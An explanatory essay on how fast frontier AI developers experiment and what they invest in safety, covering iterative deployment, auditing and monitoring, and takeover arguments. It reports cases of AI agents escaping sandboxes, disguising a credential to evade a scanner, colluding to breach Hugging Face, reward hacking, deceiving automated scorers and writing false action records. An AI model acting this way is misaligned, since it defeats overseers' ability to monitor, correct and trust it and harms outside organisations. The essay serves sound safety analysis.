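# The pace of experimentation and investment in safety in frontier AI development

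## What does a developer trade when it chooses between speed and safety?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and compete to release the next one. Theory gives only a rough idea of how a new model will behave, so developers work largely by trial and error. They train a model, test it, deploy it and correct what goes wrong. A faster developer completes more of these rounds in a year but has less time to act on what it learns from each, and some mistakes with a powerful model may leave no chance for correction.

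### How a frontier model is made

Researchers first try a new training method or data mix on a small model that costs little to train. They then repeat whatever worked at larger sizes, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI computing, distinguishes these "derisking runs" from the final training run, which produces the version a company releases.

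Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that three AI developers each spent more than three quarters of their research and development computing budget on work other than final training runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this computing in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, machine-written training data, basic research and unreleased models. Final runs took 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. The estimates have wide margins of error, and the OpenAI figure is two years old.

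Once the developer has used its experiments to choose a recipe, it begins pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. This can take tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and receives a reward when it succeeds. Many of these tasks now give the model tools, so it runs code or operates other software while it trains. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counts frontier RL runs among the company's riskiest work because these tools can put a very capable model in contact with sensitive systems and networks.

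Developers test what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone break into a company's network, and how it behaves, both during and after training. Performance on these tests does not reliably predict performance in the world, and some models can now distinguish a test from real use.

When a model passes, the company usually uses it internally first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, treats this internal deployment as a key source of both the benefits and the risks of frontier AI. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a company may configure the model differently than it would for public release, give it privileged access and use it for higher-stakes work, with no public users to notice when something goes wrong. OpenAI staff can connect a model in internal use to the internet, the messaging service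 Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家.

Public release comes last, and a developer can choose how widely to open access. It may admit a few trusted customers, sell access to everyone while the model stays on its own servers, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. A developer can alter or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights.

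Regulation mostly applies to that last stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes current rules as requiring little disclosure about development and internal use. However, *AI Behind Closed Doors* examined more than 20 legal texts and found that most use "deploy" in a way that could cover internal use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development itself, and that progress in capabilities has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. Developers can add a check between any two stages, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues.

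### Three speeds

A developer that promises to slow down may mean that it will run fewer experiments, make each model only a little larger than the last, or wait longer before releasing its models. It can change any of these without changing the others, though people often treat them as a single speed.

OpenAI has varied the timing of its releases and the size of its training runs separately. In 2019 it finished GPT-2, an early language model, and at first withheld it for fear of malicious use, which delayed the release without shrinking the model. OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more training computation for each whole-numbered generation of GPT, according to Epoch AI, but GPT-5, released in 2025, used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, and came out within months of it. Raw computation understates the size of such a step, because better algorithms and longer reinforcement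 learning (RL) can make a model more capable without a larger pretraining run. Researchers therefore often compare models by effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned RL run on hold but continued smaller training runs and evaluations.

Suppose developer A multiplies its training computation by 10 once a year, while developer B multiplies its own by about 3.2 every six months. After a year, both have grown about tenfold, since 3.2 times 3.2 is roughly 10, but B has also trained a mid-sized model along the way and had the chance to find out how it behaves. B would seem hastier to someone who counted releases, even though its yearly growth is the same as A's.

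Iterative deployment means releasing successive models in stages so that a developer can apply what it learns from one to the next. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Fortune (2025) that it works best when releases are very frequent and each changes little. He doubted that OpenAI could keep to that pattern, because some of its systems might differ significantly from what it had released before. In his view, frequent release is cautious only if the changes are small, and a developer that makes large changes in infrequent releases gets little of the benefit.

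### What can go wrong, and what can be put right

Most safety work addresses two kinds of failure, misuse and misalignment. In misuse, a person uses a model for fraud, surveillance or an attack on a computer network. In misalignment, a model pursues aims or takes actions its developers did not intend. One familiar form is reward hacking, where a model in training finds a way to collect the reward without doing the task. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a 2025 statement of principles, adds a broader category, societal disruption, which includes rising inequality and social tension. Such disruption can happen even when a model works exactly as its developers and users intend.

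Misuse and misalignment call for caution at different stages. Delaying a release is a fair defence against misuse, because outsiders can hardly misuse an unreleased model unless they steal it. Delay does much less against misalignment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI research model, still in training and never used by customers, exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet.

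OpenAI contained that model, tightened its defences and resumed training on 1 October. The failure was reversible because the developer could repair the damage and try again. An irreversible failure is one from which the developer or society cannot recover. The usual examples are hypothetical, such as a model that helps someone start a pandemic or one that permanently escapes all human control. OpenAI describes possible harms ranging from trouble for a single person to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

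A failure can be severe but reversible, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a bank for a week. Developers cannot always tell beforehand whether a failure would be reversible, because much depends on how soon somebody notices it. An agent that breaks out of its test environment may be a nuisance if staff stop it within an hour, but much worse if it operates undetected for a month.

### What safety investment buys

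Safety investment is the people, money, computation, time and revenue that a developer commits or gives up to make such failures rarer or less damaging. The work it supports is mostly alignment research, testing, security and monitoring. Alignment research aims to change the model so that it is less likely to act harmfully. Testing is meant to find dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before they can do harm. Security limits what a model can reach, for instance by confining it to a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and protects its weights from theft. Monitoring tracks what the model does while it works, so that people can step in.

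All of this requires skilled people, and money alone does not produce them quickly. Alignment researchers design the training that discourages deception and reward hacking, engineers rebuild the systems in which models train, and someone has to respond to alarms. Under arrangements OpenAI described in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams together. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Money pays for salaries, outside testers and chips.

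Monitoring can require considerable computation. OpenAI's monitoring begins with simple detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The company estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute (the computation used to run a model rather than adjust its weights), though this varies considerably by type of work. For example, a hypothetical developer that has 120 units of computation and needs one unit of monitoring for every five units of model use could run 100 units of models and would use the other 20 to monitor them, so its experiments would shrink by a sixth. OpenAI's estimate covers only monitoring, not the computation used for alignment research or testing.

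Lost time and revenue are harder to see in a budget. OpenAI reported that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", with many training and evaluation jobs waiting until engineers moved them to safer systems. A product that comes out three months late earns nothing in those months, and customers may sign with a rival. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the company later said its September pause had hurt its competitive position, but gives no figure. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also put off the company's stock-market listing beyond 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do.

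### Where speed and safety help each other, and where they compete

Some safety research requires capable models. Researchers can learn little about detecting deception from a model too weak to deceive its overseers, and a developer that stopped at small models would study problems that only loosely resemble the real ones. Capable models can also assist with safety work. OpenAI reported in 2025 that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in a model's work, and that it had used the reasoning ability of its model o1 to improve o1's own alignment. By August 2026, OpenAI expected that models would soon do most of its security work.

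There is some evidence that better models help with safety work. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. But people at the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards and that the two groups had not verified the repairs. Better models do strengthen the defences, but it is much less clear that the defences are catching up with the models they have to contain. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI conceded that using greater intelligence to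 align still more intelligent systems was "not yet proven".

Speed and safety compete for much the same staff and machines. An engineer who is rebuilding a sandbox, for example, is not preparing the next training run. This overlap also allowed OpenAI to shift resources towards safety when it paused training in August 2026, a shift Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. By Denain and Wu's estimate, a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research computation came to about as much as it spent on all its final training runs. Had OpenAI moved that tenth to safety, it would most likely have cut experiments, which used most of the computation.

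Moving faster can also leave less time for safety testing. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's work on severe risks, answered that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". He may have been right, since automated tests can quickly do work that once took people weeks. But a short review cannot catch a problem that appears only in the second month of testing. Safety is also harder to measure than skill at mathematics, as OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 statement. When safety work and capability work compete for the same week, safety is therefore harder to defend against a team that can point to a rising score.

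Developers have a commercial reason for some caution, because a failed experiment costs more in a larger training run. Epoch AI suggests that the leading companies may therefore keep to proven methods while poorer rivals try riskier ideas. That caution protects the investment, but a run can go to plan and produce an excellent product that the company still cannot control.

Slowing everything at once also affects safety research, because alignment researchers use the same models and computing clusters as everyone else. When OpenAI restricted its research systems in 2026, it had to prioritize safety and alignment work for access to the new ones.

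### What people disagree about

The most basic dispute is whether trial and error can be safe at all. OpenAI's 2025 statement describes progress as continuous and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Critics answer that a new model may differ too much from the last for those lessons to apply, and that nobody learns from an irreparable failure.

People who agree on the danger still disagree about how fast to go. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, while Anthropic held that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. A month later the heads of both companies endorsed a slower pace, along with Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among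 those who objected that rivals abroad would use the time to catch up. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November, gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it, so agreeing on that aim does not settle how fast to go.

The remaining dispute is over how to divide safety resources. Better monitoring does not make a model behave better, and a well-behaved model can still be stolen, so spending on one kind of safety work leaves gaps that other kinds would have to fill. A developer that decides to spend more on safety must still choose whether to fund a few big projects, spend the money in stages as results come in, or spread it over many approaches in case the favourite is wrong.

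## Why might building and releasing models step by step make AI safer?

The debate over the safety of trial and error predates frontier AI. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies learn what is dangerous mainly by trying things, and that many small, survivable errors teach them how to avoid or withstand large ones. He used the term "trial without error" for a policy of forbidding every trial until someone has proved it harmless. Such a policy, he argued, prevents people from learning from the trials it forbids, and may leave in place an older danger that the new technology could have reduced.

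### Learning from survivable errors

Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which tries to prevent harm, with resilience, which builds the ability to notice harm, learn from it and recover. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain that anticipation is demanding because a regulator must know what harm to expect, how likely it is and which remedy will work without making matters worse. Resilience needs less foresight because it draws on wealth, knowledge and organisation, which are useful even against dangers that nobody predicted.

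According to the review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Elsewhere, he thought precautions could do more harm than good, because they use up money and delay benefits that would have improved health. He also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", by which a system as a whole stays stable only if its parts take risks. For example, when one firm fails with a bad design, its rivals learn to avoid the design.

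Short agreed that a society has to try unknown things on a small scale, but he doubted that trial and error deserved so much of the credit for rising safety. Scientists had discovered many hazards by carefully monitoring public health, and that monitoring might never have existed if governments had followed Wildavsky's advice. Short also objected that adding up benefits and harms across a society hides the question of fairness, since the people who suffer from an error are often not the ones who made it. An AI developer's mistake can likewise harm people who never used its product.

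Morone and Woodhouse explain in *Averting Catastrophe* (1988) that trial and error works badly for some hazards. A single trial may expose a whole population, the damage may be permanent, or the evidence may take decades to arrive, as it did with the pesticide DDT. Yet they found that US regulation of toxic chemicals, nuclear power and genetic engineering had a good safety record and a more sensible process than they had expected. Regulators had limited the possible damage at the outset and tested for errors instead of just waiting for them. Morone and Woodhouse admitted that luck might also explain the record. Martin Katzman's (1988) review of *Searching for Safety* likewise concluded that good risk management involves both anticipation and resilience.

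Wildavsky's approach suits frontier AI in one respect, because developers cannot predict a new model's behaviour well and a strategy that relies on prediction will often fail. But the rule of sacrifice works only if the damage stays with the part that took the risk. This is true when a chatbot gives bad tax advice, but not when a model helps someone start a pandemic.

### Release as a source of evidence

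OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment assumes that each model differs only modestly from the last, which keeps errors small. Its 2025 statement contrasts this with a world where general AI arrives in one sudden leap. In that world, a developer could only practise for the leap, treating weak models with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. If progress is continuous, OpenAI argues, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

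Releasing a model can provide evidence that laboratory tests cannot, because customers use models for purposes that no tester thought of. Releasing models step by step also gives everyone else time to adjust. A school can more easily adapt its exams to a slightly better model than to one that appears after five years of secret progress. But OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says it may restrict a riskier model to trusted users, or release a tool that the model developed instead of the model itself.

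In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts much of this argument, including that making current models available with proper precautions does more good than harm. But he disputes that AI progress is continuous. Several OpenAI models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, seemed to him to open up new uses suddenly, and he expects later changes in which safeguards stop working just as failures become more dangerous. He also reads the GPT-2 episode differently, arguing that although the fears about the model look silly now, OpenAI could not know that beforehand, and its caution let it find out while it could still switch the model off. He thinks iterative deployment is worthwhile only if a developer also uses it to work out when to stop.

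He also suspects that OpenAI releases models in stages mainly because this is good business, and that safety favors the same approach for now. If he is right, the company will have little commercial reason to change when safety calls for a different approach. Fortune reported a related complaint from Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, that the 2025 statement subtly tipped the company towards releasing a model unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If only overwhelming evidence counts, a developer can hardly learn from its releases when to stop.

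Continuous progress can also be very fast. *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend, however steep. In its own statement, OpenAI expects a transformation to begin within a few years and make the world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s. Another essay on OpenAI's site predicts "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" and calls for extreme caution. Such jumps could still follow a continuous trend, but a developer would have little time to learn from one before the next.

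### The case for continuity

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, argues at more length that AI progress is continuous in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The book, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contends that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Barak objects that they imagine a sharp line between today's AI and superintelligence, when real systems have improved steadily and unevenly. A model may pass human experts in one skill and remain poor at another, so there is no single day when AI goes from harmless to unstoppable. In computer security, for instance, he expects AI to match a top expert, then a top team and later the best national agencies, with noticeable gaps between these stages and with defenders also using AI.

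Barak thinks developers get more than one chance. For a catastrophe to arrive without warning, successive generations of models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. He considers it far more likely that a growing tendency to deceive people or pursue hidden goals would first cause smaller accidents. If researchers missed the tendency in the laboratory, they would see it in ordinary use.

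Critics in the comments under Barak's essay replied that lessons from failures people survive may not carry over to a model that really could take over. One of them added that current models still refuse reasonable requests, delete whole codebases and lie in their written reasoning. The critic saw little reason to trust developers' methods in much harder cases if those methods cannot bring such failures close to zero in the easy ones. Barak partly agrees, accepting that people might "explain away" the failures, so that they "had many shots and missed them all". If Barak is right, warnings are likely, but they only help if a developer is willing to stop and fix the cause.

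### Studying powerful models

Anthropic's leaders make a narrower argument, about research more than release. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told TIME in 2024 that the dangers of AI systems are "an empirical question", and that answering it requires building and studying powerful systems.

The argument also applies to models that a company studies but does not sell. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training the first Claude, and Amodei held it back for more safety testing because he feared setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. According to TIME, the decision to wait likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei suspected that it had been right, but called it "not totally clear-cut". A company that holds back a model still needs money to train the next one, and most of that money comes from customers or from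 investors who expect the company to have customers.

The MIRI essay argues that useful evidence need not come from ever stronger models, because scientists can test theories against existing observations without running an experiment that might kill everyone. It also casts doubt on the hope that capable models will solve alignment for their developers, since nobody knows how capable a model must be to do so, or whether it would become dangerous first. Both sides accept research on existing models but disagree about whether to build the next one in order to study it.

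### Revising the rules as well as the models

Developers can also use trial and error to improve their rules for handling risk. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends that companies publish rough safety policies early, try them out and keep revising them, much as they do with products. His main example is the if-then commitment, a developer's promise to adopt a stronger safeguard if a model shows some dangerous ability. Google DeepMind called the framework it released in 2024 "exploratory" and expected it to change significantly.

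Mature industries assess risk against a short list of defined outcomes. The American nuclear regulator quantifies the risk of a limited set of accidents, those that could damage a reactor's core and release radioactivity. Before a drug goes on sale, its maker generally has to measure its effects on health indicators that researchers defined in advance. AI companies have no such list. To judge whether a model would help with a biological weapon, they would need to know which weapons, which attackers and how much help, all for systems that do not exist yet. Karnofsky thinks good answers could take decades, and that firm evidence may come only after dangerous models do. He is therefore not persuaded by calls to halt AI development until risk management matures, or by calls to delay regulation until then.

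He wants critics to ask how often a company revises its policy and whether it settles the questions it left open, and to spend less effort faulting the first draft for lack of rigour. But his comparison with products has a weakness, because customers soon complain about a bad product, while a bad rule about a rare disaster can go unnoticed for years. A policy that is easy to revise is also easy to loosen, especially when the stricter version would delay a release, so frequent revision is a good sign only if outsiders can see what each change does.

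### Bumpers

In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposes a procedure for aligning models by trial and error. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman thought developers might be within a couple of years of models that could automate much of AI research, and he doubted that anyone would understand alignment well enough by then to be sure of getting it right. He would therefore focus on catching and fixing mistakes.

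The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model, training it further to be helpful, honest and harmless. At several points in this process, researchers audit the model with many methods at once. They may examine its internal activity, try to provoke bad behaviour, or prompt it to step outside its usual role as an assistant. Bowman does not expect any single method to be reliable, but he thinks half a dozen, each built to a high standard, should be enough to detect potentially catastrophic misalignment in models of roughly expert human ability.

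If an audit turns up a warning sign, the researchers look for its cause. They might read the training logs, run the same test on earlier saved versions of the model or try a small experiment. Sometimes the fix is as simple as rewriting a faulty reward or removing badly labelled data. They then rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change the process and train again, so that they correct the cause rather than just hide the warning sign.

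The team repeats this until the audits find no problems. If the same problem keeps coming back, the team changes its plans and tries to explain why alignment looks so hard. Once a model passes, the company deploys it internally and externally, and monitors it in case it needs to go back for diagnosis. Bowman is betting that the process will end after fairly few rounds, and that a model that passes is very likely to be aligned.

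The audits help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of six tests misses 30% of misaligned models. If the misses are independent, only about 7 in 10,000 misaligned models pass all six. But if one in twenty is skilled enough to fool every test, at least 5% get through, however many similar tests the developer adds. Mowshowitz objects to OpenAI's layered safeguards on these grounds, arguing that the skills that get a model past one layer mostly get it past the others. When the stakes are high, he would count four more layers as at most one extra chance.

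Bowman proposes checking tests for misalignment by having researchers who know every test deliberately build a misaligned model that is as likely as possible to pass them all. The tests need work if the researchers succeed. If they fail, the developer has only indirect evidence of safety, because a small team cannot try every way a model might be misaligned.

Bowman concedes that his approach has several drawbacks. It largely gives up on the confident, principled argument that an ideal safety case would contain. Repeated retraining can also select for models that pass the tests without being safe. Findings may be ambiguous because an honest error can look like a deliberate act. He accepts that the decision to investigate will depend partly on the risks that competitors are taking. Each round could force the developer to discard much of an expensive training run. A model that reasons about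 safety far better than people do might also find a way past the tests that no human tester could have imagined. Bowman hopes that trustworthy models of human-expert level will be doing much of the safety research by then, a hope that the MIRI essay questions.

### Repairs in practice

Anthropic had already gone through this process on a small scale. Before it released Claude 3.7, its evaluations of partly trained versions showed reward hacking on programming tasks. Anthropic adjusted its fine-tuning in response, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

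OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a fuller example, from July 2026. It describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, staff saw the model behave in ways that their existing evaluations had missed. On one task, they told it to post its results only to Slack. The project's public instructions asked for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post them there. On another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together where the scanner would not recognise it.

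OpenAI suspended access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. Staff then replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to connect to other employees' computing resources. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion.

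The episode is good evidence that cautious use can expose faults that tests miss. OpenAI also found that when it improved the model's results on tests it had built from real incidents, the model behaved more safely in actual use. The case for iteration depends on that link. It is harder to say how much safer the model became, because the company gave no catch rate, published its own assessment of severity, and warned that a replayed task does not always lead the model to misbehave in the same way. Since all this happened inside the company, it is better evidence for trying a model with a few monitored users than for selling it to the public.

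OpenAI could not undo everything, even in this case. It quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. This did no harm because the method was only a better way to train a small language model.

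## When does learning from failures stop working?

Developers can rely on trial and error as long as somebody notices each failure, people survive it, investigators can trace it to a cause, the developer repairs that cause before taking the next larger step, and the repair still works on stronger models. If any one of these conditions fails, meeting the others may not be enough. For example, a developer may repair every known fault within a day and still be in danger from one that takes three months to find.

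Two incidents from 2026 show how well these conditions hold in practice. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents that it meant to keep apart and offline. The agents made contact with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the events did not affect OpenAI's products or its customers' data.

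Later that month, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of the same kind.

### Somebody notices the failure

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that humanity will probably survive if trial and error works for AI alignment, so he wants researchers to focus on cases where it does not. Trial and error could fail because of a sudden jump in capability or because a model deliberately deceives its developers, but Wentworth thinks hidden problems are a simpler and more dependable cause of failure.

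Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers soon write software that fails silently. The customers are no better off, and the executive can no longer see what needs fixing. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they rate well, has a similar effect. It fixes some problems, but the ones that remain are mostly ones the raters overlook. This can happen even if the model is neither clever nor deceitful.

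Organisations create incentives to hide problems all the time, and humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that the people in those organisations lacked the means to wipe out humanity. That is a fair answer, but it also means that hidden problems are fatal only when combined with very powerful technology. With weaker systems, people often discover a hidden problem through the damage it does.

Some failures stay hidden because nobody knows what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm took decades of large-scale use to appear, so no short laboratory trial would have revealed it. A developer could ask an AI system what to look for, but the developer would have to check the answer. Wentworth compares this to a medieval lord who hears from one adviser that a strange powder will explode and from another that it is harmless. The lord does not know enough chemistry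 to tell which is right.

Noticing a failure is of little use until the news reaches someone who can stop the work. At OpenAI in 2026, agents sent their first unauthorised message on 12 May, and in late May an internal team observed both the messages and forbidden internet access. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and about seven weeks after OpenAI's own staff first saw something wrong. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what their colleagues had seen.

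Anthropic took longer to discover its failures, but found them quickly once it looked. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got into outside systems. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had published its own failure, according to Fortune (2026). It could not have relied on the victims to report the breaches, because two of the three had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude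 Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

A model can also make its own failures harder to notice if it recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour. In 2025, an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping the checks on its program. The agents in the Hugging Face incident thought much more about how they would be judged. OpenAI found that agents reasoned at length about the automated scorer, and that some had read the published paper behind their test. Most already had the correct answer by cheating, but many kept going for days because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

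Some agents also tried to mislead the scorer about what they had done. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues examined contained a false record of an agent's actions. These false records were mostly small trials and fairly obvious, and the agents meant them for the automated scorer, but human reviewers rely on the same transcripts.

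Claude made a different mistake. It recognised that it was in an exercise but took real systems on the internet for part of it, according to Mexico Business News. Both kinds of error make test results harder to interpret. If a new model misbehaves less often in tests than the last one did, it may be better behaved or just better at spotting tests.

### People survive it

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes the best-known case that AI development will eventually fail this condition. He accepts that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but he expects that a sufficiently capable misaligned system would kill everyone. Developers would therefore have to get alignment right on what he calls the "first critical try", because nobody would be left to learn from a mistake.

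Yudkowsky thinks that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, researchers would work out which of their ideas held up. He would accept a system that did something enormously useful with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people, so his pessimism does not come from a demand for perfect safety. He worries about the combination of a single try and a time limit. Because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. If the leader stopped at a weak and safe system, that would not prevent a rival from building a stronger one.

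Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to a different claim, that nobody can learn about alignment from failures before that try. Christiano thinks researchers can learn a great deal by building small models of alignment failures and measuring how far they are from understanding what goes on inside a network. He also doubts that a single failure would end humanity without warning. Before any AI could easily overpower humanity, he expects somewhat weaker systems either to have killed people in more mundane ways or to have greatly advanced human research.

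In his reply, Christiano concedes that an AI takeover could look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist and no agreed alarm beforehand. He also points out that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment. In most industries a design that does not work eventually loses its customers, but an unaligned AI product could sell well until it caused a disaster. He concludes that having only one critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but affects the science less. The two men therefore agree that at some point a developer will have to judge whether it has learned enough, and that a wrong judgement may be final. They disagree about how much the developer can learn before that point.

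A developer faces a milder version of this problem whenever a training run or release carries even a small chance of irreversible failure. If that chance is p at each step, the chance of avoiding such a failure over n steps is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, the chance of avoiding failure is 99% after one step but only about 49% after 70. When p is 4%, it is still about 6% after 70 steps. A long run without disaster is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, particularly if the next model is more capable than any before it.

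If the hazard changes from step to step, the chance of survival is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) and so on. Over an endless series of steps, this product stays above zero only if every hazard is below 100% and the hazards add up to a finite total. For example, if the first step has a hazard of 1% and better safety work halves the hazard at each later step, the hazards add up to 2% and the chance of surviving all the steps is about 98%.

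Now suppose that the hazard also begins at 1% but falls more slowly, to 1 in 101 at the second step, 1 in 102 at the third, and so on. Each step is safer than the last, and the hazard approaches zero. But the sum of the hazards grows without limit, so the chance of surviving n steps, 99/(99 + n), also approaches zero. It is 50% after 99 steps and 10% after 891. These figures are invented, since nobody knows how to measure the hazard of a frontier training run, and no company will take an endless number of steps. Still, the example shows that steady improvement in safety is not enough. The hazard has to fall quickly, even as the models become more powerful.

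After the 2026 incidents, Hugging Face and OpenAI could still repair their systems and try again. Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected systems. A few effects were harder to reverse, as when agents copied private test data into a public dataset.

### Investigators can trace it to a cause

In its first statement about the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. Five weeks later, the investigators had a different explanation. A developer that believed the first explanation might only have hidden the solutions more carefully.

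Cotra admits that before she began, she wrongly assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and gone looking for answers. She and her colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 had worked together on the attack. Since the agents could already obtain the answers, most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn more about the scorer so that they could deceive it. Some even risked failing their own tasks to help the group learn.

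OpenAI's analysis named four patterns behind this behaviour. The models engaged in reward hacking, persisted with tasks that appeared impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. The test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198. The company also found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. In some cases, the model had received a reward after it cheated.

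That is the most useful kind of explanation, because the developer can change what it rewards. But OpenAI claims only that the rewards "may have contributed" to what happened later. To be more certain, it would have to train a similar model without those rewards and see whether the behaviour still appeared.

The investigation also had limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded both the early signs in May and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) adds that the investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They found no case of agents successfully rewriting old logs, but Cotra could not rule out that some did so after 13 July. If agents learn to alter records of their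 actions, investigators will struggle to establish what happened, let alone what caused it.

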